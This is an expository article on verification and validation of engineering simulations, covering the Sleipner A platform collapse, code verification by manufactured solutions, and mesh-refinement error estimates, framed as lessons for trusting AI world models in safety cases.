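# Grid convergence and simulation verification as models for trusting AI world models

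## Simulation, verification, validation and world models: the basic terms

Engineers use computer simulations to predict how a structure or machine will behave before anyone builds it. Over several decades, they have developed a practice called verification and validation for deciding how far to trust the results. They test the program, estimate the numerical error in a particular answer, and compare the answer with measurements. AI researchers now build predictive models called world models, many of which learn from recorded data how an environment behaves. Some researchers propose using world models as evidence that an AI system is safe, which raises the question of how much of the engineers' practice applies to them.

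### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform that the Norwegian state oil company Statoil was building for the North Sea. Its base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Where the straight walls between the cells met, they enclosed small triangular voids called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down, so their walls had to withstand the pressure of the fjord. On 23 August 1991, the contractor was lowering the base near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck when a tricell wall failed. The pumps could not keep up, and the structure sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million, including $180 million for the structure itself.

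Statoil's investigators traced the failure to the design calculations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). The designers had used the finite-element method, which divides a structure into a mesh of small blocks, or elements, and approximately solves the equations for its internal forces. Their mesh had 23,000 elements. In the region that failed, the calculated shear forces (which push one slice of wall sideways past the next) were only 53% of the correct values. They had also detailed the steel reinforcement badly at the corners of the tricells and had never designed the joint between the walls separately.

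The strength calculation was also wrong, and it too made the wall seem safer than it was. The concrete code that the designers followed put the wall's limit at 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. A later analysis by Collins and colleagues, which used a better model of how reinforced concrete behaves, predicted 62 metres.

*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by NAFEMS, an association for engineers who work with simulation, shows that one line of arithmetic would have exposed the shear error. By symmetry, each end of a wall under uniform pressure carries half the load, so the shear at the end is V = pL/2, where p is the pressure and L the span, however stiff the surrounding concrete is. On a mesh of distorted elements like Sleipner's, the shear calculated from the stress at the centre of an element is about 48% in error even at that point. The error rises to 62% if a designer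 uses that value for the end of the wall, where the shear is greatest.

Repeating the calculation on finer meshes would have revealed a problem but not established the correct shear. On NAFEMS's coarse meshes, the shear just to one side of the critical section had the wrong sign. On the finest mesh, the answers still differed by about 20%, depending on where the analyst took the stresses from. The wall ends in a sharp corner, where the idealised stress is infinite, and this distorts the calculated stresses nearby. Adding up the forces at the mesh points instead gives the exact shear on every mesh. NAFEMS used a flat model and simpler elements than the designers' three-dimensional blocks, so its percentages illustrate how the error arises but do not reproduce the original calculation.

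It is unclear whether the check would have saved the platform. Statoil's team thought that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own analysis. Figures from Collins and colleagues suggest that correct forces might still have prevented the collapse. The wall had no stirrups (steel links through its thickness) at the point of failure, partly because the analysis underestimated the shear there. Continuing the stirrups upward would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water head, enough for the 70 metres it was about to face but not for the 105 metres that a safety factor of 1.5 required. The project's costly and very formal quality assurance did not catch these errors. The engineers then designed the replacement by hand, and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

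### Where the error in a simulation comes from

Let y be the true value of a quantity of interest, meaning the output on which a decision depends, such as the shear in a wall. Let f be the value that an exact solution of the model's equations would give, and f_h the value that the computer returns on a mesh of spacing h. Then

f_h − y = (f_h − f) + (f − y).

The difference f_h − f is numerical error, which arises in solving the equations. The difference f − y is modelling error, which would remain even if a computer solved the equations exactly. *Verification of Codes and Calculations* (Roache, 1998), a paper on computational fluid dynamics, illustrates the distinction. Applying a program for incompressible flow to a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20 will give a useless answer because the equations are wrong for that problem, even though the program solves them correctly.

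Six sources of error recur often enough to need names.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Work that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong equations | The real system follows other laws than the model's | A strength formula allows 120 m of water on a wall that fails at 65 m | Validation |
| Wrong inputs | Good equations receive bad geometry, material data or boundary conditions | The real wall is thinner than the one in the drawing | Input checks and validation |
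| Programming mistakes | The program solves something other than its stated equations | A missing declaration leaves results correct only for whole-number settings | Code verification |
| Discretisation | The mesh is too coarse or too distorted | Sleipner's shear at 53% of the correct value | Solution verification |
| Incomplete iteration | The solver stops before its successive corrections have settled | A flow still drifting when the run ends | Solution verification |
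| Rounding | The computer keeps a limited number of digits | Subtracting two nearly equal large numbers | Solution verification |

A simulation that relies on random draws also has sampling error, so a thousand runs cannot reliably estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million collision. Distorted elements have no separate row because Roache argues that a bad mesh increases the discretisation error without adding a new kind. Roache does count the user's mistakes in setting up a problem and interpreting the output as a kind of error. Sleipner probably belongs partly in that category, because the shear depends so much on how an analyst extracts it from the same solution.

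Engineers also distinguish error from uncertainty. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, using definitions from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), defines an error as a recognisable deficiency that is not due to lack of knowledge, and an uncertainty as a potential deficiency that is due to lack of knowledge. A coarse mesh introduces error. Not knowing the strength of the concrete in a particular wall is an uncertainty, which more computing cannot remove.

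### Verification, calibration and validation

Code verification means showing that a program solves its equations correctly, by running it on problems with known answers. Solution verification means estimating the numerical error in a particular result whose exact answer is unknown. Both definitions follow ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Even a good program needs solution verification, though people often assume otherwise, and Roache complains that salespeople encourage this belief. A test may establish how quickly a program's error shrinks as the mesh gets finer, but that rate alone is not enough to estimate the error in a later calculation on a new shape. Sleipner is a good example of why both are needed, since Statoil blamed the analysis and the detailing,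 and its findings mention no bug in the software.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with measurements. Common turbulence models, for instance, contain half a dozen coefficients that engineers fit to experiments because theory does not supply them. According to the NPARC Alliance glossary, calibration improves agreement for one class of problems but may make the code less general. This matters for AI because training a neural network on observations is calibration of millions or billions of parameters.

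Validation compares a model's predictions with observations to measure how well the model represents reality for a stated use. The validation half of ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) gives the example of a traffic model for planning roads, which should be tested against data from rush hour rather than a quiet Sunday morning. The range of conditions covered by the observations is called the validation domain, and the intended use may extend beyond it. The NPARC Alliance glossary states that verification and validation cannot formally provide an accuracy estimate for predictions outside this domain. At best, an engineer can cite the verification results and the most similar validated case.

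Code verification comes first, then solution verification, then comparison with experiment, and the equation above shows why. Suppose the true drag on a wing is 100 units, the model's equations give 108, and a coarse mesh lowers the result by 8. The computed value then matches the wind tunnel measurement. Refining the mesh would make the agreement worse, but without refinement an engineer would trust a model that is 8% wrong. Calibrating before verification can also hide errors. If the equations are sound and the only error comes from the mesh, an engineer can still tune a coefficient until the numbers match, but the error will return when the mesh or shape changes. Calibration therefore has to follow verification, and validation needs measurements that the calibration did not use.

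Roache's further reason is that experiments are less reliable than they look. Results differ between wind tunnels, and may differ between runs in the same tunnel. He wants code verification finished before any comparison with experiment begins, though he accepts that disagreement with a well-established benchmark should raise suspicion about the program or the experiment.

Some philosophers and earth scientists reject the terms "verification" and "validation". Oreskes and colleagues argued in a widely quoted paper that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Roache's reply is scornful, but he has a point. Engineers claim only that a model's error stays within a tolerance over a range of conditions, which is weaker than claiming that the model is true and can be tested.

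### Other uses of the word "verification"

In formal methods, a branch of computer science, verification means mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. The proof is always relative to a model of the system and its surroundings. Such a proof could establish that a finite-element program implements its formulas exactly without establishing whether 23,000 elements are enough for Sleipner. Roache treats the program as a black box. He considers reading the source code neither necessary nor sufficient for verification, and relies on how the error behaves in test runs.

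Machine-learning researchers use "verification" more loosely, for almost any check. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes an agent verifying that a plan respects physical constraints and a physics engine verifying a single predicted step. Terms differ so much between disciplines that working groups from several engineering societies have agreed to build a "Rosetta Stone" that maps one discipline's terms onto another's, according to the conference session *Development and Application of Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification Standards*.

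From here on, "verification" by itself has the engineering sense, "formal verification" means proof, and the machine-learning sense becomes plain "checking".

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The definition comes from military and industrial practice, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply it to the most capable AI systems. A safety case has a claim about outcomes, an argument that breaks the claim into parts, and evidence for each part. It also has a stated scope, outside which it lapses. For Sleipner it might have run:

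*Claim:* the tricell walls will hold while the contractor lowers the base to receive its deck.

The argument is that the walls can withstand the greatest shear they will undergo. The evidence is the finite-element analysis for the shear and the concrete design code for the walls' strength.

The logic is sound, but both pieces of evidence were false, and reviewers who checked only the logic would have passed the argument. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, and they acknowledge critics who think safety cases produce false assurance. Their own sketch for an AI system defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million that an event kills a thousand or more people. Nobody can directly observe a rate that low before deployment, so any claim that the risk is below this threshold has to rely on some kind of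 model.

### World models

A world model predicts what happens in an environment, usually in response to actions. Given the current state and an action, it returns the next state or a probability distribution over next states. Feeding each prediction back in as the new state produces a longer simulated future, called a rollout, in which small errors can compound. Usage varies between fields. As Chu and colleagues note, a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its video frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) judges it by whether the agent performs better. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Neither test validates a model for a safety claim, because that would require measuring its errors in the particular quantity the claim depends on.

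Chu and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for models that are at least partly learned. For questions of trust, it helps to also include models that an AI writes out explicitly, and to distinguish three kinds of world model.

Some world models learn from data alone. A video predictor generates the next frames of a scene. A latent-state predictor compresses its observations into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list changes. Nobody has written down governing equations for either kind of model, so it is unclear what the exact solution f would be, or how to split the model's total error into a numerical part and a modelling part.

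A surrogate is a fast learned model that reproduces the output of a slower simulation, such as a neural network trained on the results of a numerical weather model. The slow simulation serves as a reference, so engineers can rerun it where they have the computing time and measure how far the surrogate's output differs. A surrogate that closely matches the simulation will still reproduce any errors the simulation has.

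The remaining kind is an explicit model that an AI writes as a program or a set of equations. People can read it, run it on test problems and change it line by line. Engineers have some experience verifying machine-written code. Roache reports that he and his colleagues first used their code verification method on about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that a symbolic-algebra system had generated, which nobody could have checked by reading. Their tests could show that the program solved its equations. Checking whether an AI has chosen the right equations requires validation, as it would if a person had chosen them.

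For each kind, the question is what would justify relying on it for a stated use and with a stated error, as engineers now rely on a well-tested simulation.

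## Checking that a code solves its equations correctly

The most rigorous way to verify a code is to refine the mesh on a problem with a known answer and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. That prediction relies on a theorem about which numerical schemes approach the right answer.

### Consistency, stability and convergence

Consider a stretched string that sags under a load. In suitable units its displacement u satisfies −u'' = f on the interval from 0 to 1, where f now stands for the load at each point, and u is zero at both ends. A program cannot store u everywhere, so it stores values u_i at points a distance h apart and replaces the second derivative with a central difference:

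−(u_{i+1} − 2u_i + u_{i−1}) / h² = f_i.

The exact solution does not quite satisfy this formula. A Taylor expansion shows by how much it misses:

(u(x+h) − 2u(x) + u(x−h)) / h² = u''(x) + (h²/12) u''''(x) + higher powers of h.

Everything after u'' is the truncation error, the amount by which the exact solution fails to satisfy the discrete equations. The discretisation error is the difference between the computed and exact solutions. As Roache points out, people often call the discretisation error "truncation error", but the theorem depends on distinguishing the two. A scheme is consistent if its truncation error goes to zero with h. The power of h in the leading term, here 2, is the formal order of accuracy.

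Consistency is not enough to make the answer right. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, works out the truncation error of a simple scheme for heat flow, ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x², which steps forward in time. The leading terms are proportional to Δt and Δx², so the scheme is consistent. Now suppose rounding leaves a tiny sawtooth in the temperatures, slightly too high at one point and slightly too low at the next. Each time step multiplies the sawtooth by 1 − 4s, where s = αΔt/Δx². If s is 0.4, the factor is −0.6 and the sawtooth dies away. If an analyst then halves both Δx and Δt, the truncation error falls but s rises to 0.8, and the factor becomes −2.2. Another halving makes it −5.4. The finer the mesh, the faster the answer blows up. (Cutting Δt by four whenever Δx halves would keep s at 0.4 and avoid the trouble.)

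The missing property is stability. A scheme is stable if a disturbance in the discrete equations changes the computed answer by at most K times the size of the disturbance, with the same K for every mesh. A problem is well-posed if it has a single solution that depends continuously on the data. By the Lax equivalence theorem, a consistent scheme for a well-posed linear problem converges to the exact solution if and only if it is stable.

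The "if" half has a short proof, which Tekriwal, Duraisamy and Jeannin (2021), in *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes*, checked with the proof assistant Coq. Let A_h be the discrete operator on the left of the string formula, u the exact solution at the mesh points and u_h the computed one. Since A_h u_h = f, the truncation error is τ = A_h u − f = A_h (u − u_h). Inverting A_h gives u − u_h = A_h⁻¹ τ, and stability means that A_h⁻¹ enlarges nothing by more than K. Therefore

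size of (u − u_h) ≤ K × size of τ,

and if τ goes to zero, so does the error. For the string, K is 1/8 on every mesh. With a load of π² sin(πx) and h = 1/4, the largest truncation error is 0.497, so the error in the answer cannot exceed 0.062. It is in fact 0.053. The "only if" half takes more functional analysis: an unstable scheme must fail to converge for at least some data.

This theorem is why engineers can expect a better answer from a finer mesh. An engineer refining the mesh around a new wing does not know the exact solution, and results that change less and less show only that the program is approaching some answer. If the scheme is consistent and stable, that answer is the solution of the stated equations, and a mathematician can prove both properties without knowing the solution. The inequality also gives the rate of convergence. If the truncation error is proportional to h², the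 error in the answer shrinks at least as fast. But the theorem only describes the limit as the mesh is refined. Judging whether a particular mesh is fine enough requires an estimate of the error when the exact solution is unknown.

It also covers only linear problems, while airflow and many other engineering problems are nonlinear. Where the solution is smooth, mathematicians can often linearise around it and prove convergence for fine enough meshes. For flows with shocks, Lax and Burton Wendroff proved that if a scheme that conserves mass, momentum and energy converges, its limit satisfies the conservation laws in integral form. Their result doesn't establish that the scheme converges, or that the limit is the physically correct solution. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, concedes that nobody has a convergence proof for realistic systems. He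 thinks that applying a logician's standard of proof to engineering does great harm, and complains of stakeholders who would cancel nuclear waste projects because nobody can prove the code correct. He may be right, but without a proof, engineers have to judge whether a nonlinear code converges by extrapolating from tests.

Codes that solve linear equations also need testing, because the theorem applies to the scheme on paper, and a program with one wrong sign implements a different scheme.

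### The method of manufactured solutions

A code can be checked by comparing its output with an exact solution, but difficult equations have few exact solutions, and those few tend to be too simple to test every term. In Couette flow, where fluid fills the gap between two plates and one plate slides, the velocity varies linearly across the gap. Its second derivative is zero, so the viscous diffusion term is also zero, and a code could get that term wrong and still match the exact solution. Roache recalls that vendors' early claims of accuracy for flow codes relied on problems like this.

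In 1984 Roache and Stanly Steinberg described a systematic way around the difficulty by choosing a solution first and then working out which problem it solves. Roy describes the method in six steps. One of Roache's examples uses Burgers' equation, a simplified one-dimensional model of fluid flow.

1. Write down the governing equations: u_t + u u_x − α u_xx = 0, where subscripts denote derivatives.
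2. Choose a solution, for instance U = A + sin(x − Ct), with A and C constant.
3. Substitute U into the equation. It does not fit, and leaves a remainder Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)] cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct). Put Q on the right-hand side as a source term, and U becomes an exact solution of the modified equation.
4. Take the starting and boundary values from U, and run the program on several meshes.
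5. Measure the error on each mesh, usually both its root mean square and its maximum over all points.
6. Calculate the observed order of accuracy, p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r, where r is the ratio of the mesh spacings, and compare it with the formal order.

Algebra software does the substitution for larger systems and writes the source term out as code.

U does not have to resemble any real flow, because the test concerns only the mathematics. Roache considers realism a disadvantage, since realistic flows often barely exercise some of the terms. Roy recommends choosing smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, making sure none of their derivatives vanish, and keeping the terms of the equation comparable in size. The solution should also stay within the range of values the code can handle. For example, if the code takes the square root of temperature, the temperature should never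 be negative.

Errors from rounding and incomplete iteration can make the calculated p inaccurate, so Roy wants both to be at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. This is difficult with high-order schemes. *OpenSBLI* (2016) describes a system that writes flow solvers automatically, and reports tests of the generated code at even orders from 2 to 12. The results matched theory except at order 12, probably because the error had already reached the limit of machine precision.

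### A worked example

For the string, we can choose the exact solution u = sin(πx). Then f = −u'' = π² sin(πx), the ends are at zero as required, and the displacement at the midpoint is 1. Central differences give midpoint errors of 0.0530, 0.01295 and 0.00322 at h = 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each halving of h divides the error by about four (4.09, then 4.02), so the observed order is 2.03 and then 2.01. The program passes the test because these values are close to the formal order of 2.

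Suppose instead that a programmer has made the second difference 1% too large. The midpoint errors become 0.0426, 0.0029 and −0.0067. On the middle mesh the faulty program is more accurate than the correct one, so anyone who ran only that mesh would prefer it. With further refinement the error settles near −0.0099, because the program is converging to the solution of a slightly different equation.

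A mistake at the boundary is harder to spot. Suppose the right-hand condition fixes the string's slope, u'(1), instead of its height, and the manufactured solution is u = sin(πx) + x², whose exact midpoint value is 1.25. The correct program calculates the slope from points on both sides of the end, including an extra one just outside the interval, which is accurate to second order. The faulty program uses the last two points, (u_N − u_{N−1})/h, which is accurate only to first order. Their other equations are the same.

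| Spacing h | Midpoint error, correct slope | Midpoint error, one-sided slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.0286 | 0.0964 |
| 1/8 | −0.0073 | 0.0552 |
| 1/16 | −0.0018 | 0.0294 |
| 1/32 | −0.0005 | 0.0152 |
| Observed order, last two meshes | 2.00 | 0.96 |

The faulty program produces a smooth curve, and its midpoint value falls steadily towards 1.25 and is about 1% off on the finest mesh. An expert looking at a plot would probably accept this output, and it would pass a test that checked only whether the error shrinks. The observed order reveals the mistake, which is why Roy ranks the order test above expert judgement, the size of the error and convergence alone.

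The first choice of solution, u = sin(πx), would not have revealed this bug. The leading error of the one-sided slope is proportional to u'' at the end of the string, where u'' is zero for this solution, so both programs would have given identical answers on every mesh. This is the reason for the advice about vanishing derivatives.

The same thing happens in working codes. Roache describes a commercial groundwater program in which a first-order error in a single corner cell reduced the whole solution to first order. In another program, a crude extrapolation of the aquifer's thickness along one boundary had the same effect. He finds that newcomers who expected the test to be too insensitive later complain that it is too sensitive.

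### Which mistakes order tests find

The best controlled evidence comes from a blind trial in Salari and Knupp (2000), *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*. Knupp planted mistakes in a fluid dynamics code that Salari had written and already verified, and Salari then tested the altered versions. According to Roache's summary, there were 21 cases, including one with no mistake, and Salari found all ten mistakes that would affect accuracy and several less serious ones. The mistakes Salari missed were formal ones that did not change the order of convergence. This is a strong result, though the sample is small, and Salari was an expert in the method testing his own code.

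In *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2004), Roy, Nelson and colleagues tested two aerodynamics codes, Premo and Wind, on meshes from 9×9 to 129×129 points and found bugs. For the test with friction, they set the viscosity to about half a million times that of air so that the viscous terms would be large enough to check. Both codes eventually showed second-order accuracy. Before that, the team found that switching off one option had also set a gradient to zero, which reduced the scheme to first order. They also found that someone had accidentally activated the terms for a rotating frame, which left an error that did not shrink as the mesh got finer.

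These two bugs show the typical symptoms, a reduced order and an error that levels off. In *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation*, Freno, Matula and Johnson (2020) produced both symptoms by planting four errors in an electromagnetics code. One error increased the numerical integration weights by 1%, which made the method inconsistent. Another left the method consistent but reduced it to first order, and the test detected both errors.

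The observed order of convergence can differ from the formal order even when the program has no bug. According to Roache, Shawn Pautz expected third-order convergence from a radiation transport code, based on a one-dimensional analysis, but found second order for some measures of the error in several dimensions. Roache treats such a code as verified at the order it achieves. An error in the test can also cause a mismatch. Ryan Bond and colleagues found that their algebra software had written the source term's constants in single precision, which corrupted their first results. William Rider, a reviewer quoted by Roache, objects that source terms in general are difficult and prone to error, and Roache accepts that the method is a burden.

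It is also unclear how close the two orders must be, for example whether a fourth-order method should pass with 3.95 or 3.89. In *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, Wu and Mitchell find only loose guidance in textbooks, which suggest agreement to about two significant figures. They tried to replace this judgement with statistics. They used a tool that systematically makes many small changes to a program, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant, and checked whether the changes made the program less accurate. The results varied too much between algorithms to give an automatic test.

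### Which mistakes they miss

One of Wu and Mitchell's planted bugs added an error proportional to h⁴ to a fourth-order integration rule. No order test could detect it, because the program still converged to the right answer at the right rate. Wu and Mitchell doubt whether it should count as a bug. Order tests also miss mistakes that only slow a program down, and Roache is content with that because those mistakes do not affect accuracy.

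Untested options are a more serious gap. Roy and colleagues say they did not verify Premo and Wind for stretched or curved meshes, accuracy in time, or fluids whose viscosity varies. A thesis, *Code Verification and Numerical Accuracy Assessment for Finite Volume CFD Codes*, tests more options in another flow code, including unsteady flow, turbulence models and three-dimensional meshes, and reports more coding mistakes. A large code may offer a hundred combinations of options. Roache estimates that one good manufactured solution could replace ten simplified classical ones, which would reduce the number of mesh studies from 1,000 to 100. That is still a lot of work, and he warns users not to assume that anyone has done it for a commercial, open-source or government code.

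Users can do some code verification themselves. According to a NAFEMS book on the subject, an order test does not require access to the source code. The test needs a problem with an exact solution, and if that solution is manufactured, the program must also let the user add a source term. Many commercial codes allow this, but by no means all.

Manufactured solutions are normally smooth, so shocks and sharp material boundaries need special treatment, which researchers have developed only for certain cases. Researchers can also skip solving the equations and insert the exact solution into the discrete formula, which measures the truncation error directly. *Code Verification for Practically Singular Equations* (2022) shows that when the equations are singular (they have more than one solution), this check cannot detect certain coding errors, and the discretisation error is a more effective measure.

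An order test also cannot detect badly chosen equations. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), a paper on a plasma simulation code, treats the model's ability to explain experiments as outside the scope of code verification. The strength of Sleipner's walls was overstated by a formula, and a program that evaluated that formula correctly would have passed every test in this section.

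Verification still matters for judging the equations. If a team compares model M with experiments using a program that contains an unknown error E, it has validated M plus E. Another team that programs M correctly will get different results. Roache reports that turbulence codes nominally containing the same model have given different results, partly because of coding errors and partly because the published descriptions are incomplete.

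### The need for independent equations

The method of manufactured solutions works only if the equations are written down separately from the program. The tester derives the source term from the equations on paper, so a discrepancy between paper and program shows up as an error of the wrong size or order. If the program were the only description of the model, the tester would have to derive the equations from the code. A wrong sign in the code would then carry over into the equations and the source term, and the program would pass the test.

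Conventional simulation meets this condition naturally. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of a conventional model begin with governing equations, while developers of a learned model typically begin with examples of inputs and outputs. Exceptions include networks trained to satisfy a known equation. A program that an AI writes can also meet the condition if someone states the equations separately. But a video predictor trained on recordings has no equation into which a tester could substitute a chosen solution, and no formal order of accuracy with which to compare the result.

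## Estimating the error of a result by refining the mesh

A manufactured solution can show that a program works, but an engineer calculating the drag on a new wing has no exact answer to compare with, so she has to estimate the error from the computed results. The usual method is to repeat the calculation on several meshes, see how quickly the answer changes, and extrapolate to a mesh of zero spacing. This method works with almost any simulation and needs no access to the source code. It can also give a tiny error estimate for a badly wrong result, so engineers need to know when to distrust it.

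### From Richardson to the grid convergence index

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson introduced the extrapolation in a 1911 paper on approximate solutions of differential equations, which he applied to the stresses in a masonry dam. According to *Convergence Analysis of Turbulent Flow Solutions* (Atkins, 2018), that paper only sketched the method. Richardson gave the formula in a 1927 paper with J. A. Gaunt, "The Deferred Approach to the Limit".

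The sagging string from the previous section shows why it works. Central differences put the midpoint at 1.01295 when h = 1/8 and at 1.00322 when h = 1/16. The error is roughly proportional to h², so halving h removes about three quarters of it. The remaining error is therefore about a third of the change between the two results, or 0.00324. Subtracting this from 1.00322 gives 0.99998. The exact answer is 1, so the subtraction reduces the error more than a hundredfold.

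For the general case, let f1, f2 and f3 be the results on a fine, a medium and a coarse mesh with spacings h, rh and r²h. Suppose that

f(h) = f0 + C h^p,

where f0 is the value at zero spacing. (Researchers who study how neural networks improve with size fit a curve of the same form.) There are three unknowns, f0, C and p, and three results to find them from. Subtracting neighbouring results removes f0:

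f2 − f1 = C h^p (r^p − 1),

f3 − f2 = C h^p r^p (r^p − 1).

Dividing the second line by the first leaves r^p, so the observed order is

p = ln[(f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1)] / ln r.

The first line also gives C h^p, which is the error on the fine mesh. Removing it from f1 gives the extrapolated value:

f0 = f1 + (f1 − f2) / (r^p − 1).

Many engineers simply report the percentage change between two meshes, but that figure depends on how different the meshes are. If a second-order code has a 1% error on its fine mesh, the result changes by 3% when the coarse spacing is twice the fine one, and by only 0.21% when it is 1.1 times. Roache proposed the grid convergence index in *Perspective* (1994) to put all refinement studies on one scale:

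GCI = F × |(f2 − f1) / f1| / (r^p − 1),

where F is a safety factor. With F = 3, a doubled spacing and a second-order method, the threes cancel and the GCI is just the percentage change. For any other study, the formula gives roughly the change that a second-order doubling would have produced. Roache added that editors and reviewers could calculate the index from published numbers if authors were reluctant to.

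Engineers now use the GCI as an error band around the result. *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty* (2021) stresses that the band is centred on the fine-mesh value f1, not on the extrapolated value f0. Engineers use the extrapolation to judge the size of the error, but they often avoid using f0 itself as the answer, partly because extrapolating magnifies rounding and iteration errors. An extrapolated flow may also fail to conserve mass, momentum and energy even if the original solutions did.

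The meshes should differ only in spacing. The simplest way to arrange this is to build the fine mesh and delete every other line in each direction, which gives a refinement ratio r of 2. A smaller ratio takes less computation but makes the error estimate noisier. At r = 1.1, a second-order estimate multiplies the difference between two results by 4.8, along with any stray error in it, whereas at r = 2 it divides the difference by 3.

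### NASA's inlet example

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, demonstrates the method on a supersonic engine inlet. The quantity of interest is the pressure recovery, the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that remains after the air passes through the inlet. Each mesh has half the spacing of the one before.

| Mesh | Relative spacing | Pressure recovery |
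|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 | 0.97050 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.96854 |
| Coarse | 4 | 0.96178 |

1. The result changes by 0.00676 from coarse to medium and by 0.00196 from medium to fine.
2. The ratio of the changes is 3.449, so p = ln 3.449 / ln 2 = 1.786.
3. The estimated error on the fine mesh is 0.00196 / (3.449 − 1) = 0.00080, and the extrapolated value is 0.97130.
4. With a safety factor of 1.25, the GCI is 1.25 × 0.00080 / 0.97050 = 0.103%.

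The observed order of convergence is below the code's formal order of 2, which the tutorial attributes to stretched cells, shocks, turbulence modelling and other complications. The tutorial centres its error band on the extrapolated value, reporting the final answer as 0.97130 with a band of 0.001. The usual convention centres the band on the finest-grid value, which gives 0.97050 ± 0.00100.

### A check that almost any sequence passes

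These formulas assume that all three meshes are in the asymptotic range, where a single power of h dominates the error. The tutorial checks this by calculating a second GCI from the medium and coarse meshes, which comes to 0.356%. In the asymptotic range, the second GCI should be r^p times the first. The ratio 0.356249 / (3.449 × 0.103083) is 1.002, so the tutorial concludes that the solutions are "well within the asymptotic range".

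The check is nearly empty. Written out in full, the ratio is

GCI23 / (r^p GCI12) = (1 / r^p) × (f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1) × f1 / f2.

The analyst found p by setting r^p equal to (f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1), so these terms cancel whatever the data are. What remains is f1/f2, or 0.97050 / 0.96854 = 1.002. It shows only that the two finest results are close together. (The program that accompanies the tutorial prints 0.99798, which is f2/f1.)

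Suppose the coarse mesh had given 0.96650 instead. The observed order would be 0.06, and the extrapolated pressure recovery would be 1.019, which is impossible because the air would leave with more total pressure than it entered with. The ratio would still be 1.002. Even a sequence whose changes grew with each refinement would pass the ratio check. The GCI itself would rise to 6.2%, which would be some warning.

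People still rely on this ratio. *An Improved Finite Element Modeling Method for Triply Periodic Minimal Surface Structures* (2025) takes a value near 1 to mean that a solution is in the asymptotic range. *SIREN* (2026), a paper on a program that calculates ship waves, also tabulates the ratio. It flags results that are not monotonic or have an observed order below 0.5 as well, and these flags are more informative than the ratio.

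The check provides some information if p comes from a source other than the same three results. With the formal order of 2, NASA's ratio becomes 0.864, which shows that the inlet results do not quite follow the expected law. A fourth mesh provides a better test because its result could contradict the fitted curve, which predicts a pressure recovery of 0.97107 at half the finest spacing. *Grid-converged Solution and Analysis of the Unsteady Viscous Flow* (2017) used a known order and several meshes to study a two-dimensional shock tube. Results from the 3000×1500, 4000×2000 and 5000×2500 meshes fell on a line, but the result from the 2000×1000 mesh did not, so two million cells were too few for the asymptotic range, even in two dimensions.

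A solution can also be accurate before it reaches that range. Lockard (2010), in *In search of grid converged solutions*, differentiated a smooth bell-shaped curve numerically with several formulas. The higher-order formulas reached an acceptable error of 0.1% to 1% well before they showed their formal order, and one of them needed more than 100 points to show it. A result that fails an order check therefore has an unreliable error estimate, but it may still be accurate.

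### Safety factors and how often the band is right

Without a safety factor, Richardson's estimate is about as likely to be too small as too large. In *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Phillips and Roy compared about 1.6 million estimates with the true errors and found that the plain estimate was at least as large as the true error in 49.8% of cases.

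Roache recommends a safety factor of 3 when there are only two meshes and the engineer has to assume the order, and 1.25 when three or more meshes give an observed order near the formal one. *Incremental Costs and Benefits of Calculation Verification* (Roache, 2004) gives an example with meshes of 100, 90 and 80 cells in each direction. In a three-dimensional flow that changes with time, computing time rises as the fourth power of the number of cells in each direction, so the three runs take 1, 0.66 and 0.41 units. The third run adds only about 25% to the computing time of the first two, and can shrink a 12% error band to 5%. The band shrinks this much only if the observed order is near the formal one, which the engineer can't know until the third run is done.

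Engineers commonly treat the GCI as a 95% band. Mesh error is not random, so the figure can only mean that the band has contained the true error in about 95% of past cases. According to Xing and Stern's *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, Roache and an ASME committee based the figure on more than 500 cases from dozens of groups but published no statistical analysis. Xing and Stern tested it on 329 sets of three meshes from 17 studies in which the answer was known exactly or very accurately. The GCI with a factor of 1.25 contained the error in 83.9% of the sets. Coverage was 92.6% when the observed order was within 10% of the formal order, and 45% when it was more than 10% above the formal order.

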